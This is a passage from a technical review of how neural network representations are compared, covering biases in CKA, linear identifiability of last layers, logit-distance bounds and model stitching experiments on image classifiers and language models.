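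| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its sign in all four families.

This does not establish that larger models converge in their global geometry, which remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are represented by only three sizes each, and the result depends on how the activations are prepared. With Huh and colleagues' preparation, BLOOMZ's middle layer had a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the shuffled average. When each activation vector was simply scaled to unit length, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Calibrating a maximum is still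 a valid way to test whether any two layers are more alike than chance, but the size of the calibrated score does not reliably show whether similarity grows with scale.

### Untrained networks

Two representations can be more alike than chance for reasons other than training. Two untrained networks of similar design may respond alike because they receive the same inputs, and similar inputs can remain similar after passing through random weights. A shuffled baseline does not correct for this, because breaking the match between inputs also removes the similarity that untrained networks can show.

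*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using their activations at the last token of each of 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It also compared untrained versions of 14 of the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar.

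They used the standard formula for linear CKA and do not mention debiasing. With 800 inputs, unrelated random data with 4,096 units, a common width for models of this size, would score about 0.84. Real activations have a lower effective dimension, but the bias could still affect trained and untrained models differently. The bias cannot explain the whole difference, because the overlap between five nearest neighbours, which has a chance level below 0.01, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

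The choice of layers also affects the score. Elsewhere in the paper, the average score for trained models is 0.000 at the embedding layer, 0.944 in middle layers, and 0.274 over the layers after a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. The middle-layer average is higher than the average for untrained models.

Tang and colleagues found the opposite with debiased CKA. They compared seven pretrained language models on 200 questions and got an average score of 0.69, which fell to 0.46 when they replaced all the weights with random ones. Debiasing may account for part of the disagreement with Usama and Chang, but the models, prompts and layers also differ, so it is unclear whether training generally makes language models more or less alike. Both results show that much of a high score can be present before training, so untrained copies of the same networks are a useful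 baseline.

### Outliers and dominant directions

Because CKA weights directions by variance, a few unusual inputs can determine most of the score. Davari and colleagues showed in 2023 that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs in activation space. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group could raise or lower the score almost at will without changing what the network does.

Suppose we add a unit to network A that has an output weight of zero and an activation of 10 on the first input and 0 on the other three. A's output doesn't change, but CKA between the old and new versions of A is only 0.53. If we add the same unit to network C as well, CKA between A and C rises from 0.71 to more than 0.99, because the unit makes the first input an outlier in both networks and the rest of the geometry has little effect on the score.

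Ordinary training can also make some directions dominate the variance in a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

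By shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a much larger shift. Variance was therefore a poor guide to how much each feature affected the output.

Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present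 in 50%.

Because CKA gives more weight to high-variance features, it can rate networks with different features as nearly identical, or networks with the same features as dissimilar. Suppose two networks each represent two independent features, one with nine times the variance of the other. If the networks share only the dominant feature, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If they share both features but the dominant one in the first network is the weak one in the second, CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22.

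The bias can also favour harder features. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify an object's colour, shape and texture. Colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance in the representations of convolutional networks without residual connections, but in ResNets shape explained the most, although it was the hardest. Adding relations between objects to the task changed the pattern again. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

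### Do the scores track behaviour?

An index that gives weak directions little weight may miss changes in behaviour, as CKA did in Ding and colleagues' deletion test. None of the 24 indices in the ReSi benchmark did best on all six tests, so switching to another index is not a general solution.

Usama and Chang found that models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Finite-sample bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two sets were about the same size (201 and 224 problems). The pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

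The reported CKA is also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). This evidence is weaker, because the two sets of problems can differ in size and ordinary CKA tends to be higher on smaller sets.

Similarity scores do not reliably show whether one model was derived from another. Tang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models. The average debiased CKA was 0.801 between versions of the same model and 0.646 between different models, but the two ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the 0.674 it scored with its own instruction-tuned version.

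## What equal behaviour implies about internal representations

Networks A, B and C all return x₁ + x₂, but C has lost information that A and B keep. Their internal representations can differ this much partly because each network has only one output. A language model outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so if two models agree on all of these probabilities, their representations in the layer just before the output can differ much less.

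### Equal outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about models with two parts. An embedding function f turns an input x into a vector of M numbers, and an unembedding function g assigns a vector of the same length to every possible label y. The inner products of these vectors determine the probabilities:

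p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector, y is the next token, and g(y) holds that token's output weights. Many image classifiers have the same form.

Suppose that a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives every label the same probability as the first model on every input. The proof then runs as follows:

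1. Take two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms and equating the two models gives (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))ᵀf*(x).
2. Do this for M pairs of labels. Let the M difference vectors of the first model be the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second the columns of L*. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
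3. If L and L* are invertible, then f(x) = Af*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ. Since A does not depend on x, a single invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's on every input.

This property is called linear identifiability. The last step depends on the diversity condition, which requires M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and therefore at least M + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 units in its last layer and about 50,000 tokens as labels, far more than the minimum of 769.

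A classifier with ten classes and 64 units in its last layer cannot meet the condition. Ten classes give only nine independent differences, so equal outputs constrain at most nine directions of the layer. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two such networks shared only about ten dimensions in that layer. The single output of A, B and C likewise constrains only one direction. If the networks also had to return x₁ − x₂, every two-unit hidden layer would be an invertible linear map of every other, and C could not do the task with one unit.

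The layers below f can have any design, because the proof does not depend on it. The two layers must carry the same information, but their geometry can differ because A may stretch some directions and shrink others. Mean CCA between them must be 1, while CKA can be much lower.

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so experiments can only check whether the theorem holds approximately. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and found that the last layers were much more strongly correlated than any of three earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, fitted maps between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error, as a fraction of the representation's diameter, was 0.219 after reordering the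 units, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Rotation and rescaling gave most of the improvement, so these two models were closer in geometry than the theorem requires.

### Nearly equal outputs

The usual measure of how far apart two models' outputs are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y | x) log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)),

summed over labels and averaged over inputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this can be as small as one likes while the last layers remain far from any linear relation.

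A small version of their construction has four labels, equally many images of each, and two units in the last layer. In the first model, the label vectors have length ρ and point north (cat), east (dog), south (truck) and west (ship). Each image's embedding has length 1 and points towards its own label. In the second model, the dog and truck vectors are swapped, and so are the embeddings of their images. Both models rank the correct label first for every image, but they give the wrong labels different probabilities. For a picture of a cat, the first model makes dog e^ρ times as probable as truck, and the second does the reverse.

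As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct label. The KL divergence is 0.033 when ρ = 5 and less than 0.0005 when ρ = 10. The embeddings do not change, and mean CCA between them stays at 0.5. In the pair of models that Nielsen and colleagues simulated, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

This is possible because KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so disagreement about very improbable labels adds almost nothing to the divergence. But the proof of linear identifiability uses the log-ratios of those labels as much as those of any other label.

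Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar swap when they trained classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55. Their output distributions were not close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The pair is therefore evidence that equally good models can differ internally, but not that models with nearly identical probabilities do so in practice. Ten classes are also crowded in two dimensions, which may make swaps more common than in a wider layer.

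A guarantee returns if the distance between outputs compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance as follows. For each label y, they divide log p(y | x) by the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), where y₀ is a reference label. They subtract the second model's value from the first's and take the standard deviation of the result over inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest value they find. (Further terms, with a very small weight in their experiments, make it a true metric.)

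If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity is measured from 0 to 1 and ignores suitable linear maps, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two units but about 0.00065 for 768. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a simpler version. The logits are the inner products f(x)ᵀg(y), shifted so that they sum to zero for each input. If d² is the mean squared distance between two models' logit vectors, then

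mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of their M directions. In the example with four labels, d² = 2ρ², so the logit distance grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

If every label has probability at least τ, a small KL divergence does limit d², but only to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million.

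The difference has practical consequences for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students trained to minimize KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.52 with the teacher. Students trained to minimize squared logit distance reached 49.3% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.76. On synthetic pictures of birds, a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer, but did little better than chance on the last layer of the KL-trained students. These results do not isolate the effect described by the theorem, because on two of the three datasets the logit-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher.

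### Four classes of linear network

The theorem doesn't determine what the rest of a hidden layer does when the layer has more units than the outputs can constrain. Braun and colleagues answered that question for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. They derived every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the training error and described four overlapping classes of these solutions. In the table, H is the matrix of hidden activations on the training inputs.

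| Class of solution | What it also minimizes | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues tested RSA by randomly changing networks' weights while keeping the function they compute fixed. Scores that involved a least-squares network drifted unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between networks from the two minimum-norm classes stayed constant, but they were below 1 when the networks came from different classes, because each class fixes a different similarity matrix. An RSA score is therefore reliable evidence about function only if both networks belong to a class that fixes the similarity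 matrix, and a researcher who has just trained them may not know whether they do.

Networks that compute the same function everywhere have the same test error and respond identically to noisy inputs, so neither test error nor robustness to input noise can distinguish them. Adding noise to the weights can separate them, because it disturbs the hidden layer's activations as they pass to the output. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled weight noise, the expected loss rises with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², so the most robust networks are exactly those with minimum representation norm.

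Adding independent noise of small variance s² to every weight in A, B and C raises the expected squared error by about 6s² in A and B but only 4s² in C, the smallest possible increase for this function. Part of B's extra error comes from its unused second unit, because the noise gives that unit a small output weight, which adds a small multiple of x₁ − x₂ to the output.

Braun and colleagues found the same tendency in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. They rescaled units, duplicated units or added units that had no effect, all without changing what the networks computed. They then added noise to the weights, and test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals.

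Training does not necessarily reach these constrained solutions, but penalties on large weights push towards minimum weight norm. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, has a similar effect in an idealized deep linear model. Every layer of one such network ends up with the same representation, up to a rotation, as every layer of another, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most solutions that minimize the loss do not have this property. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, reports such alignment between six-layer networks trained on transformed images of digits, including networks with tanh units.

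The theorem is too strong to describe most practical networks. If every layer of one network matched every layer of the other, no similarity index could distinguish layers by depth. CKA did so almost perfectly in Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways the alignment can fail.

### The middle layers of large models

No theorem yet shows that two large language models with nearly equal outputs must have similar middle layers. The results above apply either to the last layer or to linear networks, and in 2025 Nielsen and colleagues described extending them to earlier layers as an open problem.

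Nelson and colleagues have since proved that two networks must approximately agree at a hidden layer, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if their outputs are fully determined and the later layers roughly preserve distances. Under these conditions, the distances between outputs nearly determine the distances between hidden activations. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + K, the error in the agreement is proportional to √(2K + K²), which is zero when they preserve distances exactly.

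The condition is hard to test in real models, and there is reason to doubt that many of them meet it closely. For example, a classifier that gives almost the same output for very different photographs of cats has not preserved the distances between them. Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction in small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input), where they could control the distortion directly. Less distortion led to closer agreement between retrained networks.

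For ReLU networks, some theorems apply to the middle layers without this condition. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which a network's function determines its hidden layers up to the order and positive scaling of their units. The theorem applies to networks of the same shape whose outputs agree exactly, and it excludes special cases such as units with no effect on the output.

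Checking a few layers at a time does not always establish that a whole network is identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs three successive layers in which the first two together are identifiable, as are the last two, but all three together are not. The first two layers produce only a limited range of values, on which every unit in the third layer stays positive. The third layer therefore acts as a linear layer, which allows some of the weight changes that leave a linear network's function unchanged.

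Experiments on language models suggest that the agreement near the output does not extend far into earlier layers. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted an affine map from the final hidden states of one model to those of another, then used the second model's output weights to choose the next token. With its own output weights, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. With the map and Llama3-8B's output weights, it answered 68 correctly, more than the 58 Llama3-8B answered on its own. Such maps worked only at the last one or two layers and failed almost entirely at early and middle ones.

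Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share an output space, which is not evidence that they reason alike. Usama and Chang found high CKA between middle layers, but a few dominant directions can produce high CKA, so their result does not contradict this conclusion. The middle layers may still hold the same information in forms that no affine map can align, so the failure of an affine map does not prove that they compute different things.

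## Model stitching: joining the first half of one network to the second half of another

Model stitching extends Gorbett and Jana's test from the last layer to any depth. A researcher connects the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver) through a simple map called the stitching layer. If the combined network performs well, the receiver's late layers can use the sender's representation. A similarity index cannot establish this, because it is computed without running the receiver's late layers on that representation.

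### The procedure

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks, so that only the stitching layer can change.
2. Choose a layer in each network for the join. For networks of the same design, this is usually the same depth in both.
3. Choose the family of maps to which the stitching layer may belong. Most researchers use affine maps and apply the same map at every image position or token.
4. Fit the stitching layer by task-loss matching or direct matching.
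5. Measure the stitching penalty on held-out data.
6. Repeat the test with an untrained sender as a control.

Let R_send and R_rec be the early layers of the sender and receiver, T_rec the receiver's late layers, and S the stitching layer. The stitched network computes T_rec(S(R_send(x))). Task-loss matching chooses S to minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(T_rec(S(R_send(xᵢ))), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and yᵢ is the correct answer. Direct matching minimizes

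(1/N) Σᵢ ‖S(R_send(xᵢ)) − R_rec(xᵢ)‖².

Direct matching needs only recorded activations, and for affine maps it is an ordinary least-squares problem. Task-loss matching requires backpropagating through the receiver's frozen layers. With either method, the stitching penalty is the loss or error of the stitched network minus that of the intact receiver. A negative penalty means the receiver performs better with the sender's early layers than with its own.

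The map must be weak because a powerful one could learn the task itself, and a low penalty would then reveal little about the sender. Bansal and colleagues saw this when they retrained all the layers above the join and found that the network could perform well even if its early layers were untrained. The family of maps also determines which differences count. For example, if only orthogonal matrices are allowed, rotating the sender's representation doesn't affect the penalty, but stretching it along a single direction can.

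Testing an untrained sender shows how much of a result depends on what the sender learned. In Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers, an untrained sender caused a high penalty at late layers but a low one at early layers. A low penalty near the input is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

### Stitching C into A

Network C has one hidden unit, s = x₁ + x₂. Network A has two, x₁ and x₂, and its output layer adds them. If the stitching layer maps s to (s/2, s/2), A's output layer returns s/2 + s/2 = s. The penalty is therefore zero, although linear CKA between A and C is only 0.71.

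This map is also the best linear match to A's hidden units, although it recovers only half of their variance. Its error is (x₁ − x₂)/2 on x₁ and the negative of that on x₂, so the errors cancel when A adds the units.

Many other maps also give zero task loss. For example, mapping s to (s, 0) gives the right sum, but it matches A's hidden units no better than predicting zero for both, so direct matching rules it out.

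The penalty can therefore be zero even when the two networks' representations contain different information. It depends on the receiver's task. If A also had to return x₁ − x₂, the expected squared error on that output would be at least 2 with any stitching layer.

### The first experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether different image networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first guess was wrong 43% of the time. The three senders had similar designs but different training data: ImageNet, photographs of places, or a mixture of both. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the stitching layers by task loss on ImageNet photographs and got these error rates:

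| Join after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to the task. They did not report results for an untrained sender, so some of the agreement at the first layer may not depend on training. In an expanded version of the paper, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) compared all the layers of several designs and found that compatibility depended partly on the layers' spatial resolution and the networks' depth.

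Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test the two predictions of the Anna Karenina scenario. The first is that successful networks are interchangeable. To test it, they trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different seeds, with architectures that included ResNets of several sizes, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching a pair at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points to the error. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images.

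Changing the training method made little more difference. The receiver was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The senders had learned from unlabelled images by self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and DINO, and used labels only to train a final linear classifier. The stitching penalty was at most about 5 points. Poor labels also did little harm to early layers. The first half of a network trained only to tell objects from animals, or with half its labels randomized, worked about as well in a normal receiver as the receiver's own first half. This was not true of networks trained on entirely random labels.

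The second prediction was that a better sender should improve a weaker receiver. Bansal and colleagues stitched senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images to a receiver trained on 10,000. The sender trained on the most data reduced the receiver's error. Wider senders and senders trained for longer also helped, but narrow senders did not improve wide receivers. The amount of data mattered a great deal for the middle layers but hardly at all for the first few.

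These results favour the Anna Karenina scenario, at least in image classifiers of similar design, but only as a claim about what the receiving network can use. They don't show that the networks have the same geometry or use the same algorithm.

### Least squares and task loss

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared task-loss matching with least-squares matching on convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. With task-loss matching, stitched ResNet-20s came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and even the worst join, after the first convolution, reached 80% of it. Least-squares matching worked well at many layers but failed badly at others.

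Least squares weights errors in all directions equally, but the receiver's late layers can amplify some errors and cancel others, as A's output layer does. Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares solution and continued training on the task loss. The stitched network's activations then matched the receiver's less closely, as they had to, because the least-squares solution is the closest possible match. The network still performed better, so the closest match was not the most useful one for the task.

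They also restricted the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching again did better than least squares, which favours the directions with the most variance. This is further evidence that a direction's variance is a poor measure of how much the network uses it.

Task-loss matching can fail too, particularly when the join is far from the output. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stitched DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, which was trained on images and text. Both have 24 layers. On a satellite-image task, with the join at layer 2, task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for direct matching and 53.5% for a linear classifier on the intact SigLIP2.

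Mai and colleagues blame the training process, because gradients must pass through many frozen layers before they reach the stitching layer. They first fit the stitching layer so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's final activations, then train that layer on the task loss. This raised accuracy at layer 2 to 51.7%. A high penalty may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good map.

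With the join at layer 22, the stitched network reached 71.8%, higher than linear classifiers on either model alone. The stitching layer was a two-layer network, which is more powerful than an affine map, so it could have learned part of the task itself. To check this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into each model on its own, a control known as self-stitching. Joining the two models still gave better results than self-stitching.

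### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues found that CKA often rated networks as different even when stitching worked well:

| How the sender differs from the receiver | CKA | Effect of stitching on error |
|---|---|---|
| Different seed | varies, can be 0 | rises by up to 3 points |
| Self-supervised training | 0.35–0.9 | rises by up to 5 points |
| More training data | can be 0 | falls |
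| Greater width | can be as low as 0.7 | falls |

The low CKA result for different seeds comes from earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, so the two results in that row may not come from the same networks.

They argue that stitching is the better guide in such cases because it ignores directions that don't matter for the task. Adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can give them zero weight. It can do the same with the unused unit that reduced CKA between two versions of A to 0.53. Whether this is an advantage depends on the question, since ignoring unused directions also hides that C has lost x₁ − x₂.

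Stitching is also asymmetric, so it can show that one representation is better than another, while CKA gives the same score in both directions. A stitching penalty of 3 percentage points in error is easier to interpret than a difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9. But stitching takes more computation than CKA, and its result depends on the chosen task.

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA can fall with little loss of performance. They stitched a ResNet to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the stitching layer to reduce CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed, whereas the average CKA after stitching separately trained ResNets was 0.92.

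The penalty can also be large when CKA is high. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) compares two transformers that distinguish jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from background jets. One, ParT, receives data on every particle, while the other receives only the main branch of the jet's sequence of splits, which leaves out most of the particles. CKA between the two rose from 0.76 after the first block to 0.93 after the fifth.

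Rai and Ganguly then stitched the main-branch network into ParT. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. The stitched network kept 99.1% to 99.2% of ParT's AUC of 0.984 at every depth, so AUC barely changed as CKA rose.

The penalty also looked negligible by AUC, but not by a stricter measure. With the threshold set to accept half of the top-quark jets, ParT wrongly accepted one background jet in 291, while the stitched network accepted one in 128 to 136. The main-branch network did no better when stitched to itself, which suggests that its representation, rather than ParT's late layers, limited performance. When Rai and Ganguly retrained the main-branch network on the full sequence of splits and stitched it into ParT after the fifth block, the rate of wrongly accepted background jets fell from one in 136 to one in 242,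 while CKA rose only from 0.93 to 0.96.

The join itself can cause part of the drop in performance. In this experiment, the join compressed each jet into a single vector. ParT stitched to itself after the first block kept only 29% of its background rejection, which is the number of background jets for each one wrongly accepted. Without self-stitching, one could mistake this loss for a difference between networks.

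### Stitching language models

Early attempts to stitch language models were unreliable. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes joining two sizes of GPT-2 without training a stitching layer. On film reviews, the joined model reached about 70% accuracy with three of 11 random seeds and did not clearly beat guessing (50%) with the others.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between small and large models of the same family. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same token, U maps the small model's activations to the large model's, and D maps in the opposite direction, the training loss is

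‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + α‖U(D(b)) − b‖²,

up to constant factors. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction, and the others encourage the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues chose direct matching because training on next-token prediction would have been more expensive. The table shows the models' next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
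|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the originals, but because the loss is logarithmic, a modest increase can mean a substantial drop in the probability given to the correct token. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium reduces the geometric mean of that probability by about 27% compared with GPT-2 medium alone. For the corresponding Gemma pair, the reduction is about 60%.

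The larger senders also did not improve the smaller receivers, although they had in Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers. The fitting method may explain the difference. Direct matching is fitted to reproduce the receiver's own activations, so it isn't rewarded for using anything extra that the sender provides.

These stitched models don't necessarily contradict Gorbett and Jana, whose affine maps failed at middle layers. Gorbett and Jana appear to have sent the mapped middle-layer activations straight to the receiver's output weights, skipping its remaining layers. Those weights are trained to work with final activations, so the failure doesn't show that the receiver's later layers could not have used the mapped ones. Their layer-by-layer test also joined Qwen to Llama, while Chen and colleagues stayed within one model family.

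Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer individual directions. A linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations performed about as well on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as one trained directly on the larger model. Results were mixed for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers use to change a model's output. Vectors for making Gemma respond in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

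Some parts of a language model need more than an affine map. *BridgeKV* (2026) describes a system that translates the keys and values stored by a large model's attention heads so that a smaller model can continue the text. The system adds a nonlinear correction because purely linear maps performed much worse. *NinaXander* (2026) lists other systems that connect frozen language models through cross-attention or repeated exchanges between layers. These connections may be useful in practice, but the more flexible they are, the weaker their success is as evidence that the original models are similar.

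Two versions of the same model may not need a stitching layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes swapping layers between the base version of Apertus, a 32-layer language model, and a version fine-tuned on example responses. The test required judgements about textbook summaries and used a discrimination score, where zero means no ability to tell the items apart. The base model scored 0.43. Its first 8 layers followed by the fine-tuned model's last 24 scored 0.59, while the fine-tuned model's first 8 followed by the base model's last 24 scored −0.50. Changes in the first 8 layers were therefore enough to remove the base model's ability to make this distinction.

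## Why networks that use different information can still be stitched

A low stitching penalty does not show that two networks rely on the same properties of the input. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks that they had trained to rely on different properties.

### Colours and digits

They started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added coloured backgrounds. This gave them four datasets:

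- Correlated: each digit has its own background colour, so every 0 is on red, every 1 is on green, and so on.
- Digit: the background colours are random, and the label is the digit.
- Colour: the digits are random, and the label is the background colour.
- Colour-Only: the images are plain colours with no digit, and the label is the colour.

A network must use shape to do well on Digit, but a network trained on Colour-Only has never received an image containing a shape.

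In the first experiment, Smith and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on Digit as the receiver, and fitted and tested the stitching layer on Correlated images. As is usual in stitching, the receiver could already do the task (its accuracy was 97.8%). Senders trained on any of the four datasets raised the accuracy above the receiver's own at all five joins. The Colour-Only sender reached 99.9% with the join before the first residual block.

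But the Correlated images still contain digits, and information about shape can pass through a network that doesn't use it, even one with random weights. A linear classifier identified greyscale digits with 98% accuracy from the activations before the first block of an untrained ResNet-18, and with 83% accuracy from those before the output layer.

Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits from the images. They stitched a Colour-Only sender into a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, then fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain coloured images, with one colour for each digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every join, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on digits. The plain images contained no shapes, so the sender can't have supplied any information about shape.

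They then replaced the sender with clustered noise. For each of ten classes, they picked a random point in activation space and scattered 6,000 training examples around it. The stitching layer connected this noise to the Digit receiver with no loss of accuracy.

Similar experiments with ResNet-50s gave more mixed results. One network in the table learned from Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer indicates the class, so the network has to use shape. The bird-song network classifies recordings of ten species from images of their sound spectrum. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it gives the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

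| Sender | Receiver | Data for the stitching layer | Stitched accuracy, first to last join | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylized network | ImageNet photographs | 58% to 74% | 60% |
| Stylized network | ImageNet network | Stylized images | 11% to 49% | 76% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | Clustered noise | 5% to 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet network | Bird-song network | Ten ImageNet classes | 15% to 88% | 78% |

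One passage in the paper describes the bird-song network as the sender, but the reported baselines fit the table, which lists it as the receiver.

The bird-song result is the most striking of these but proves the least. The stitched network beat the bird-song network's accuracy only at the last join, where all that remains of the receiver is its linear output layer. An affine map followed by a linear layer is a linear classifier, so the 88% shows that a linear classifier can tell ten ImageNet classes apart from an ImageNet network's last layer. The bird-song network contributed almost nothing to that accuracy.

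### How a linear map pairs unrelated classes

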